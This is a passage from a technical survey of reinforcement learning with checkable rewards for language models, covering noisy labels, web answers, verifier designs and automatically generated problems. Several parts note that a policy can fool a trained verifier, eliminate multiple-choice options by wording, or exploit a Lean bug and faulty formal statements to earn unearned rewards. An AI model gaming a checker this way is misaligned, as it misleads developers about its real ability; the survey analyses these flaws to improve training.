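| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 on a set of hard science questions |
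| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 on the same set |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 and 19.8 on two kinds of puzzle |
| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 and 1.8 on the same puzzles |

For Qwen on mathematics and science, the number of problems hardly mattered. When the eight-problem mathematics run saturated, a run with 2,048 problems was performing no better. Llama needed at least 512 problems for its gains to carry over well to new problems.

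Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model generalises while its reward is still climbing and gains little afterwards. This is partly because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and those differences disappear once every attempt at the eight problems succeeds. Wang and colleagues' model kept improving after that point, but they trained it with an entropy bonus, which Rahman and colleagues did not use.

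Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's fast saturation to poor faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning supports the final answer. They had OpenAI's o3 model judge this, and on mathematics many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not justify them. Llama appeared to memorise the eight answers, while Qwen learned methods it could use on other problems. Lack of variety does not explain the fast saturation, since Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's.

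The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, as it comes from 16 responses to each of eight problems at selected points in training. On science, all the models' reasoning was about equally faithful, but Llama learned much less. Only a combined measure, the variety among faithful responses, matched the results in all three subjects.

The experiments with wrong labels used 2,048 problems, with a chosen share of the answers replaced by the model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did about as well as with clean ones. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama got worse at 50% and above, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so the model was learning the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

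The tolerance of 30% is closer to Zhu and Kang's steady decline than it seems. A straight line between their losses at 10% and 100% gives a loss of about 3 points at 30%, which is easy to describe as "close to clean" on a chart of noisy training curves.

The losses may also differ because the model produced Zhu and Kang's wrong labels more often. Those labels were the model's most common answers overall, whereas Rahman and colleagues used its most common mistake, which can be rare on a problem that the model usually solves. If the model is right in 12 of 16 attempts, no single mistake can appear more than four times. The training rewards fit this explanation. Wrong labels raised the average reward in Zhu and Kang's runs, but lowered it when Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen. Developers whose labels come from the model they are training should therefore expect losses nearer to Zhu and Kang's.

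Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama behave like Qwen. They continued pretraining one copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Base on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned both this copy and the original on solutions to 43,500 problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution, which produced four models. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning in separate runs, one with eight problems and the other with 70% wrong labels.

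The copy given both the extra pretraining and fine-tuning on full reasoning improved most in each setting. Without the extra pretraining, fine-tuning on full reasoning led to modest gains when training used eight problems and no gains when 70% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning on final solutions mostly failed, although it helped a little in the wrong-label setting after the extra pretraining. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the standard instruction-tuned version, did not improve in either setting. Fine-tuning on full reasoning also made the models' own reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation, as expected if the explanation is right.

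These runs come closest to long chain-of-thought training because they allowed 8,192 tokens per response. Rahman and colleagues' other runs allowed 2,048. Zhu and Kang allowed 3,072, as did Wang and colleagues by default.

The fine-tuning that prepared Llama also used many correct answers. Rahman and colleagues had kept only examples of reasoning that ended in the right answer, so each of the 43,500 examples had a checked label. Llama could learn from eight problems only after this fine-tuning.

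## How well do unverified answers from the web work?

Unverified answers from the web can improve a model's scores in science and other broad subjects, as long as developers first remove the problems whose answers the checker cannot match. In competition mathematics, they are a poor substitute for checked answers. Part of the benefit comes from the variety of the questions, and a model can get that part without the web answers.

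### Web questions without the web answers

Yeo and colleagues took their web data from WebInstruct, a large collection of questions and answers from web pages. After removing near-duplicates, they had 462,000 pairs. Nobody had confirmed the answers, so they count as silver labels.

In a first experiment, they fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. One copy was trained on questions from MATH, one on questions from WebInstruct, and one on a roughly equal mix of the two. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning (RL) on the MATH problems and their gold labels. Two of the tests went beyond competition mathematics. TheoremQA has 800 questions that require theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, and they used 1,000 of its questions.

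| Questions for fine-tuning | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro | Average | Average before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.4% | 4.0% | 25.2% | 34.6% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| WebInstruct | 44.6% | 1.9% | 22.5% | 43.3% | 28.1% | 26.3% |
| Half of each | 57.3% | 3.8% | 25.1% | 42.0% | 32.1% | 30.8% |

The mixture had the best average. Its lead over MATH alone came entirely from MMLU-Pro, where it scored 7.4 points higher, while it scored slightly lower on the other three benchmarks. Its average lead over MATH alone was 2.9 points before reinforcement learning and 1.3 points after.

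For this result, Yeo and colleagues took one response from QwQ-32B-Preview to each WebInstruct question and kept it whether or not it was right. They did not use the answers in WebInstruct. The experiment therefore shows that a wider range of questions helps, even with unchecked solutions from a stronger model.

### Keeping answers that another model can reproduce

The second experiment used the web answers as rewards, so it needed answers that a program could compare. Yeo and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read each question with its web solution and extract a short final answer, or return an empty box if there was none. They then had QwQ-32B-Preview attempt each question twice and dropped questions where neither attempt matched the extracted answer, which left 115,000 of the 462,000. Since 189,000 responses matched, both attempts must have matched on about 74,000 questions and only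 one on the other 41,000.

This kind of agreement filtering works because a strong model is more likely to reach the correct answer than to repeat one particular wrong answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 web answers are wrong, and the filter keeps a problem if at least one of the model's two attempts matches the web answer. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct, the filter keeps 600 of the 800 problems with correct web answers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of repeating a wrong web answer, the filter also keeps about 20 of the other 200. The share of wrong answers falls from 20% to about 3%.

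The filter works much less well on problems that a strong model would find hard. It removes most of them and leaves a larger share of wrong labels among the rest. If the model solves such problems only 10% of the time, two attempts keep 152 of the 800 sound problems and about 20 of the bad ones, so 11% of the remaining labels are wrong.

Each wrong label that survives also matches an answer a model has already produced, and Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on the matching responses. Training on worked solutions that lead to these wrong answers makes the policy more likely to repeat them and earn the reward.

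### Rules before and after filtering

After this fine-tuning, Yeo and colleagues trained the same model in four ways, pairing either all 462,000 questions or the filtered set with either a rule-based or a model-based verifier. Each run drew 30,000 questions, with four attempts at each, and used the cosine reward and the repetition penalty.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
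|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and RL on MATH only | 59.4% | 4.0% | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuning on filtered web questions, no RL | 46.6% | 1.0% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| Then RL, unfiltered, rules | 45.4% | 3.3% | 25.9% | 35.1% |
| Then RL, unfiltered, model-based | 47.9% | 3.5% | 26.2% | 40.4% |
| Then RL, filtered, rules | 48.6% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 41.4% |
| Then RL, filtered, model-based | 47.9% | 3.8% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

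Rule-based verification did worst on unfiltered data, probably because the rules could not match answers written as free text. The cosine reward may have made this worse. It penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, so when the rules could not match an answer, it favoured longer responses whether or not they were right.

Filtering almost necessarily removed this problem, because it kept a question only if the same kind of rule-based checker had already matched at least one of QwQ's attempts to the extracted answer. Training with the rule-based checker then gave an MMLU-Pro score 6.3 points higher than without filtering.

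The model-based verifier, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, compared the last 20 lines of a response with the full web solution. It did not need a short answer, so filtering raised the MMLU-Pro score under this verifier by only 1.0 point. Yeo and colleagues conclude that rules work best after filtering, but the rules' lead over the model-based verifier is small. Rules were ahead by 1.2 points on TheoremQA and 0.7 on MATH-500, level on MMLU-Pro and behind on AIME. The evidence is firmer that rules depend on filtering much more than the model-based verifier does.

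### What the web answers added

The filtered run with rules scored 6.8 points higher than the MATH-only baseline on MMLU-Pro and 2.9 points higher on TheoremQA, but 10.8 points lower on MATH-500. Its average over the four tests was 30.4%, slightly below the baseline's 30.8%.

Both models received about the same amount of reinforcement learning. The baseline went through the 7,500 MATH problems four times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it also saw 30,000 questions and produced 120,000 responses. But the models started from different checkpoints, and the web model was already 7.5 points behind on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, so most of its final deficit on that benchmark came from the fine-tuning.

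On MMLU-Pro, the web model started 3.7 points behind the baseline but gained 13.1 points, while the baseline gained 2.6. Some of the web model's gain may be recovery from an unusually weak start, which would make it weaker evidence for the web answers. In the first experiment, fine-tuning on unfiltered web questions reached 41.1% on MMLU-Pro without any reinforcement learning, and training on MATH then raised the score to 43.3%, higher than any run that used web answers as rewards.

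Isolating the value of the web answers would require training the same checkpoint separately on each set of problems. Yeo and colleagues did not do this, but a later project that used WebInstruct came closer.

### A cleaner dataset and a trained verifier

For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with the full WebInstruct collection of about 5 million entries, many from Stack Exchange and educational sites. They traced the entries to their original pages and kept questions with a clearly identifiable answer written by a person. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to select about a million questions with short, checkable answers. They also removed mathematics problems below university level because mathematics made up too much of the set.

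Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each remaining question eight times. Ma and colleagues dropped the questions it never got right because they were probably faulty, and the ones it always got right because they were too easy. This left about 230,000 questions.

Sampling eight attempts instead of two keeps more of the hard problems. A sound problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being kept, up from 19%. But a problem with a wrong answer that the model reproduces 5% of the time also has a 34% chance of being kept, up from 10%. Dropping the problems that Gemini always solves may also remove some that a much smaller policy could still have learned from.

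Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on Gemini's verdicts to check whether a response matches the reference answer. In one example, the task is to find the work done in pushing a 1 kg box one metre across a surface with a coefficient of friction of 0.5. The reference answer is "4.9 J". The rules reject the equivalent response "4.9 N·m", but the trained verifier accepts it. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini judged correct, the rules accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier 78.7%. This gap is partly because the verifier was trained on Gemini's verdicts, and the comparison does not measure how many wrong answers it accepts. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that trained verifiers like this one still reject some correct answers that are written differently, while general-purpose models accept more of them but judge less reliably.

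The large gap in acceptance had only a small effect on training. After 120 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the trained verifier and 58.1% with rules, and the mathematics scores were within half a point of each other. This fits the finding that false negatives do limited harm. However, the run with rules levelled off after about 60 steps while the run with the verifier kept improving, probably because the rules never reward some kinds of answer.

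Ma and colleagues also trained the same base models on either the full dataset or only its mathematics questions, which is the comparison missing from the earlier study:

| Model | Training questions | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All subjects | 58.9% | 34.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics only | 56.9% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | All subjects | 66.6% | 39.5% | 53.9% |
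| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics only | 64.8% | 35.6% | 48.6% |

SuperGPQA covers graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines. Questions from other subjects raised the two general scores by about 2 to 4 points. The smaller model lost little in mathematics, and the larger one improved. The gain on MMLU-Pro is much smaller than the 13.1 points in Yeo and colleagues' run, but it is easier to attribute to the data. The mathematics questions also came from the web, so this comparison measures the benefit of variety, not the loss from replacing gold labels with silver ones.

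### Using the policy's own probabilities

A trained verifier takes up memory, and a policy may learn to fool it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes the verifier. In its method, VeriFree, the policy writes only the reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. The training program then appends the reference answer $y^*$ and uses the policy's probability of writing $y^*$ after $x$ and $z$ as the reward.

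The idea follows from exact matching. If a response earns 1 when its answer $y$ is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, the expected reward after a given chain of reasoning is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x,z)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. An ordinary verifier estimates this quantity by sampling one answer, while VeriFree computes it directly. The expected update is the same, with less random variation.

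If the policy makes four attempts at the friction problem, its probabilities of then writing "4.9 J" might be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. VeriFree uses these probabilities as rewards and subtracts from each the average of the other three, which gives advantages of +0.47, −0.07, −0.20 and −0.20. If the policy instead sampled one answer per attempt, there would be a 26% chance that none of the four would match the reference, and the group would then give no information about which reasoning was best.

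The first part of the update makes reasoning with a positive advantage more likely. The second makes the reference answer more likely after each chain of reasoning, in proportion to the probability the policy already gave it. When the reasoning leads firmly to a wrong answer, that probability is low, so the second part has little effect on what the policy writes after that reasoning.

Where the reference answer is joined to the reasoning matters, because a model may divide the same characters into different tokens depending on what follows. Training became unstable when Zhou and colleagues cut the text just after the tag that opens the answer. Moving the cut one character earlier, to a reliable token boundary, fixed the instability.

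The VeriFree experiments used about 61,000 questions from Ma and colleagues' dataset and compared VeriFree with training against those researchers' verifier. Qwen3-8B scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro before training, 67.2% after training with VeriFree and 65.9% after training with the verifier. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% with VeriFree and 63.0% with the verifier, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% and 47.0%. Removing the verifier therefore did not noticeably lower scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where scores do not depend on how the model words an answer.

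Training with VeriFree depends on how the reference answer is worded. Suppose the reference is "4.9 J" and, after sound reasoning, the policy writes "4.9 J" with probability 0.6, the equivalent "4.9 N·m" with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. A perfect verifier would give this reasoning an average reward of 0.9, but VeriFree gives it 0.6. Gupta and Joshi describe this as exchanging the false positives of model-based verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching. The exchange is good for stability because the policy gains nothing from an answer that merely looks right.

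Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of omitting equivalent forms of the reference answers by adding them to a mathematics dataset, and scores improved only slightly. The test probably understates the problem, because most mathematics answers are numbers or short expressions with few possible forms, whereas an explanation in biology can have hundreds. VeriFree's training data included only answers shorter than seven tokens, which avoided the difficulty.

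### Longer reference answers

Exact probabilities also provide almost no reward signal when answers are long. If the policy gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.53 at six tokens, 0.002 at 60 and about $10^{-28}$ at 600.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, had already proposed using the logarithm, which falls only to −63 for the 600-token answer. Their aim was to train on data such as mathematical proofs, where no simple program can check a response. Their method, JEPO, treats the chain of thought $c$ as a hidden step between the question and the reference answer $a^*$, and relies on the inequality

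$$\log \mathbb{E}_c\big[\pi(a^* \mid x,c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x,c)\big]$$

The left side is the log-probability of the reference answer averaged over all possible chains, which is hard to optimise directly. The right side is easy to estimate from sampled chains, and raising it raises a lower bound on the left.

With the logarithm, raising the probability of the reference answer from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so differences between very poor attempts have a large effect on what the policy learns. JEPO's simplest version also trains the policy to write the reference answer after every attempt, weighting all attempts equally. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" but the reference answer is 6. Training this way would teach the policy to write 6 anyway, which weakens the link between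 reasoning and answer.

A second version of JEPO averages the probabilities over several attempts before taking the logarithm, so the update weights each attempt by its share of the total probability. For the four attempts at the friction problem, the weights would be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the best reasoning has the most influence. Tang and colleagues found that this version generally worked better.

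Neither version protects much against wrong web answers. Under an ordinary check, a wrong label has no effect if no response matches it. But JEPO's weights always add up to 1, even when the policy assigns the reference answer an extremely low probability, so a wrong reference still affects the policy at full strength. This makes the method better suited to trustworthy proofs than to unfiltered web pages.

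Tang and colleagues report that JEPO was as effective as training with verifiable rewards on mathematics with short answers. On Numina, a mathematics collection in which rules can check only some of the answers, JEPO could use all the problems and did better on a lenient measure of matching. On proofs, models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to the reference proofs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. This measure is close to JEPO's training objective, and a policy could assign high probability to a reference proof without being able to write a valid proof of its own.

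### Averaging over tokens

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) deals with length by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. It compares two three-token answers, with probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.006 and 0.032, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. The fivefold difference between the products comes from one unlikely token, which might only be a synonym.

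Some reference answers are easy to guess without reasoning, so RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets when the policy answers directly, and sets any negative result to zero. If "True" has a probability of 0.5 without reasoning and 0.9 with it, the reward is 0.4. The subtracted score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it would cancel out when attempts within a group are compared. Only the cut-off at zero would still have an effect, by giving the same reward to all reasoning that made the answer less likely.

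GRPO would amplify tiny differences in this continuous reward between wrong attempts, as it would with a reward model's scores. RLPR therefore leaves out questions whose rewards vary too little, using a threshold that follows the average spread of rewards during training.

Gupta and Joshi report how well different rewards separate responses that humans labelled correct from those they labelled wrong. The measure is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It was about 0.90 for RLPR's reward, 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for rules. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the measure equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's index, so the last two figures correspond to $J = 0.38$ and $J = 0.22$.

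Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 web questions outside mathematics, again from Ma and colleagues' dataset, and averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 35.6% |
| Rules | 52.6% | 38.5% |
| General-Reasoner | 52.0% | – |
| VeriFree | 49.4% | – |
| RLPR | 53.6% | 42.3% |

Replacing the rule-based reward with the much more accurate one raised Qwen's score by only one point. It raised Llama's by 3.8 points, more than doubling the gain from training. Qwen improves under almost any reward, so the Llama result is better evidence that reward quality matters on web data.

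VeriFree did worse here than General-Reasoner, although Zhou and colleagues had found it at least as good as training with General-Reasoner's verifier. VeriFree's largest deficit was on TheoremQA, where not all answers are multiple-choice. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree on an older base model, and the two evaluations graded answers differently. Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method can get different scores from different graders, so small gaps between papers are weak evidence of a difference between methods.

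All of these runs used fairly short reasoning. VeriFree and RLPR allowed about 3,000 tokens per response, and General-Reasoner's responses averaged about 1,000 by the end of training. Yeo and colleagues allowed 14,336 tokens, so their study remains the main evidence on web answers for long chains of thought.

The mean is less sensitive than the product to an error that affects only one token. Suppose a reference answer has 20 tokens and the policy's reasoning contains a sign error. The policy might give the correct sign a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.95. Compared with error-free reasoning that gives every token 0.95, the mean falls from 0.95 to 0.90, while the product falls from 0.36 to 0.004. RLPR can still rank the two attempts correctly, but the margin is narrow and differences in style could outweigh it.

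### Rewarding other wordings

In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that RLPR and similar methods overfit to the wording of the reference answers. To measure this, they had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers and confirmed by hand that a sample of 2,000 rewrites kept the meaning. They then tracked the probability each policy assigned to the rewrites during training.

Their remedy adds a bonus for answers that differ from the reference within limits. Let $r(y^*)$ be RLPR's mean token probability for the reference, and $r(y)$ the same measure for the answer the policy actually wrote. The reward is

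$$\alpha\,r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta = \max\big(r(y^*)-r(y),\,0\big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1 and $\gamma$ sets the limit. If the policy finds the reference likely after its reasoning, Huang and colleagues assume that a somewhat less likely answer is probably another way of putting the same thing. The more confident the policy is in the reference, the more deviation the limit allows.

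The formula does not check that assumption. Suppose the policy's reasoning leads to "4.9 J", with token probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, but a random slip produces "4.7 J", where the 7 had a probability of 0.02. The mean probabilities are about 0.93 and 0.71. With $\gamma$ at 4, the difference of 0.22 is just within the limit of 0.23, so the slip earns a bonus that the exact reference answer would not. The bonus suits open-ended questions better than questions with a single numerical answer.

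Training with DARL led the policy to assign higher probability to the rewrites than training with RLPR did, and it kept the policy's entropy higher. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six reasoning benchmarks was 51.3% with DARL, up from 50.0% with RLPR. Nearly all of this gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and the average over the other five benchmarks rose by 0.2 points. For Llama, the two methods scored about the same, at 38.2% and 38.1%.

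The gains were larger on tasks further from the training questions, averaging about 12 points on both logic puzzles and programming. On writing, where many different answers can be good and the bonus should help most, the gain was only 3.4 points, as scored by a language model trained to grade writing.

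## Can checkable problems be produced automatically?

Language models and ordinary programs can produce hundreds of thousands of checkable problems, and training on them has improved models that had stopped learning from older data. Problems made from text cover many subjects, but their answers are only as reliable as the text and the model that wrote the questions. Programs generate problems with exact answers but cover fewer kinds of task. Formal proofs can be checked without a reference answer, but the statement that the policy proves may not be the one the developers intended.

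### Hiding part of a solution

Lu and colleagues used a method called Golden Goose to build GooseReason, a dataset of more than 700,000 problems. The method makes proofs and other long answers checkable by hiding part of the solution and having the policy pick the missing part from a list.

OpenAI's GPT-5 reads a question with its solution and chooses several important consecutive steps. It replaces them with a mask and writes distractors, which are wrong but resemble the hidden steps in style and length. The policy receives the masked solution and the options in random order, and the verifier checks only which option the policy picks. If the source is a messy web page, GPT-5 first extracts or summarises a useful passage, and returns nothing if it finds none.

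Take this short proof as the source: "Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even too. But then a/b was not in lowest terms." GPT-5 might hide the third and fourth sentences and offer these options:

| Option | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a = 2c. Then 2c² = 2b², so b = c and b divides a. | Wrong, because (2c)² is 4c² |
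| B | Write b = 2c. Then a² = 8c², so a and b are both even. | Wrong, because it assumes that b is even |
| C | Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even too. | Correct |
| D | Since a is even, b is odd. Then 2b² is odd, so a is odd too. | Wrong, because 2b² is even |

A blind guess on a multiple-choice question earns the reward 25% of the time with four options and 11% with nine. If the policy guesses on all eight attempts in a group, at least one earns the reward 90% of the time with four options and 61% with nine. Lucky guesses add random errors to the reward, so they should mostly slow learning. Elimination is a bigger problem because a policy can get better at it. If it learns to rule out five of nine options by their wording, a guess among the remaining four succeeds 25% of the time.

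When Lu and colleagues used three options, most of the problems were too easy for ProRL-1.5B-v2, the heavily trained small model they started from, because it looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine options, the model made both correct and wrong attempts on more than 70% of the mathematics problems. When asked to write the missing steps itself, it tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch, so more than 83% of the problems never earned a reward.

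Lu and colleagues judged GPT-5's questions on mathematics, code and science good enough to use without further filtering. However, the hidden text counts as the correct answer even if the source was wrong. The programming problems, for example, came from untested solutions written by a model. A distractor may also be a valid answer.

The same method produced about 180,000 cybersecurity problems from web pages. After 100 training steps on them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on three security benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from one multiple-choice test, where the score rose by 10.4 points, while scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7. Practice with the multiple-choice format may explain part of the gain.

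### Drawing questions from documents

Webscale-RL, from Cen and colleagues, produces short-answer questions instead of multiple-choice ones. GPT-4.1 discards unsuitable documents, and GPT-4.1-mini labels the rest by subject and assigns each up to three imagined readers. For an article on health, these might be a doctor, a patient and a journalist, who would ask different things. GPT-4.1 then writes a question for each reader, includes the context needed to answer it, and takes a number, date, name or short phrase from the document as the answer. Finally, GPT-4.1-mini checks that the document supports the answer and that the question does not reveal it. About a million documents yielded 1.2 million questions.

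GPT-4.1 does not have to solve the problem, because the answer is already in the document. The method therefore depends less on a strong model than do datasets whose answers come from one. But the final check only compares the answer with the document, so a wrong date on a web page would pass. Questions about dates and names may also test memory more than reasoning.

In the main experiment, Cen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 150,000 of the questions. The baselines continued pretraining the same model on the original documents or on cleaned-up versions of them. All the trained models also learned from the same 10,000 worked examples, so that the baselines would not lose points merely for failing to follow instructions. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

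| Training | Average | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| More pretraining on the documents | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| More pretraining on the best cleaned-up version | 48.7% | 44.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on Webscale-RL | 52.1% | 58.0% |

More than half of the 3.4-point lead over the best baseline comes from MATH-500, where some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. On the other six benchmarks, the lead averages 1.6 points. None of the baselines used reinforcement learning on a different dataset, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from these questions and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

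Cen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning matched continued pretraining on MMLU-Pro with about a hundredth of the tokens. They counted only the tokens in the source documents, not the responses the policy generated or the computation used by the language model that compared each response with the reference answer. They describe this comparison step as a bottleneck for larger runs.

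### Generating problems with programs

A program can generate a checkable problem by choosing the numbers and computing the answer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such generators, for tasks ranging from algebra and geometry to graph problems and games. One of them produced the decimal sums that Egashira and colleagues used to study flawed checkers. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) extends the library to generate corresponding problems in several languages.

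Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 problem generators by hand in *RLVE*. Many rely on the verifier being able to run code while the policy cannot. In a sorting task, for example, the verifier runs a sorting program and the policy has to work out the order in writing. Others use problems that are easier to check than to solve. To make a Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a completed grid, and the verifier only has to test whether the policy's grid obeys the rules.

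These generators can also keep their problems at a useful difficulty as the policy improves. Each starts at its easiest level. When the policy gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the highest level so far, the generator adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest. In sorting, a harder level means a longer list.

The difficulty is getting skills learned on artificial tasks to carry over to other work. Stojanovski and colleagues found strong transfer within their own library, where training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Results on outside tests were mixed. After training on the library's mathematics tasks, both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the statistical error. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama only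 1.1, which is close to the statistical error.

*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports more transfer from joining generators together. Two programs can form a chain if one's output has the same type as the other's input. One might sort a list, the next take the differences between neighbours, and a third add them up. The policy must give every intermediate result, and its reward is the share of steps it completes before its first mistake, so if it first goes wrong on the third of four steps, it earns 0.5. In another type of task, the policy sees the starting value, the final value and the steps in jumbled order, and any order that produces the final value earns the reward.

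The number of possible chains grows quickly. If each of 300 programs could precede 50 others, there would be 15,000 chains of two and 37.5 million chains of four. Xiang and colleagues compared training on 300 separate generators with training on combinations of the same 300, using equal numbers of problems and steps. The scores are averages over benchmarks in mathematics, code, logic, following instructions and reading long documents:

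| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| Separate generators | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| Combined generators | 51.3 | 61.1 |

Problems from separate generators were easier to learn than problems from combined ones, but training on them improved other skills less. With a 4-billion-parameter model, they produced higher training rewards, but the benchmark average soon stopped improving. Increasing the number of separate generators from 50 to 300 raised that average only from 50.2 to 50.4, while combining 50 of them gave 50.8. Chains of five generator steps gave 51.2 and chains of six gave 50.7, so longer chains seemed to help only up to a point, though differences this small could be chance. The 14-billion-parameter runs allowed sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, so they are better evidence about long chains of thought than most studies of training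 data.

Language models can also write the generators. Xiang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write candidate generators, then filtered them. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of both generators and verifiers. Training on the resulting problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, by a relative 27%. Both the variety of tasks and the use of verifiers contributed to the gain. A relative gain of this size can be small in absolute terms, since it would add only 2.7 points to a starting score of 10%. Automation removes the expert's labour, but a bug in a generator can affect every problem it produces.

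### Rewarding proofs

With a proof checker such as Lean, the policy receives a statement in a formal language and writes a proof. It earns the reward if the proof is accepted by Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, so nobody has to supply a reference answer or proof. The weak point is translating the original problem into the formal statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several ways in which a problem's meaning can change when it is translated into Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who overlooks these conventions can make a false claim provable or a true one unprovable. Translators also omit parts of problems; one formal statement included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the problem, which was to determine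 when the two sides are equal.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. One problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence, but under Lean's definition a smaller number trivially was one. A prover could therefore prove the stated result without doing the intended mathematics.

In training, attempts to prove an unprovable statement would be wasted because they could never earn a reward. If a statement were too weak, the model could earn a reward for an easy proof of the wrong thing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found signs of both effects in testing. Two provers had solved none of 20 statements with proven faults. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

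It is harder to say how common these faults are. The audit's 4,833 findings are mostly warnings from automatic checks on about 10,300 statements, which include several versions of the same benchmarks. One statement can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. The audit proved 398 faults, or about four per 100 statements, and half of them came from axioms or unfinished proofs in a single benchmark. This count misses most errors of meaning, which automatic checks cannot detect. Language models find more of these errors but raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

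*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mechanical test for contradictory assumptions. The test replaces the conclusion with an unrelated one and checks whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The researchers added this test after one of their statements passed as faithful in a comparison with the original, even though two of its assumptions could not both hold.

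The software around the kernel can have faults too. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug, which developers have since fixed. Such a bug is more dangerous than a single misstated problem because a policy could learn to use it on many theorems.

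### Building tasks in software

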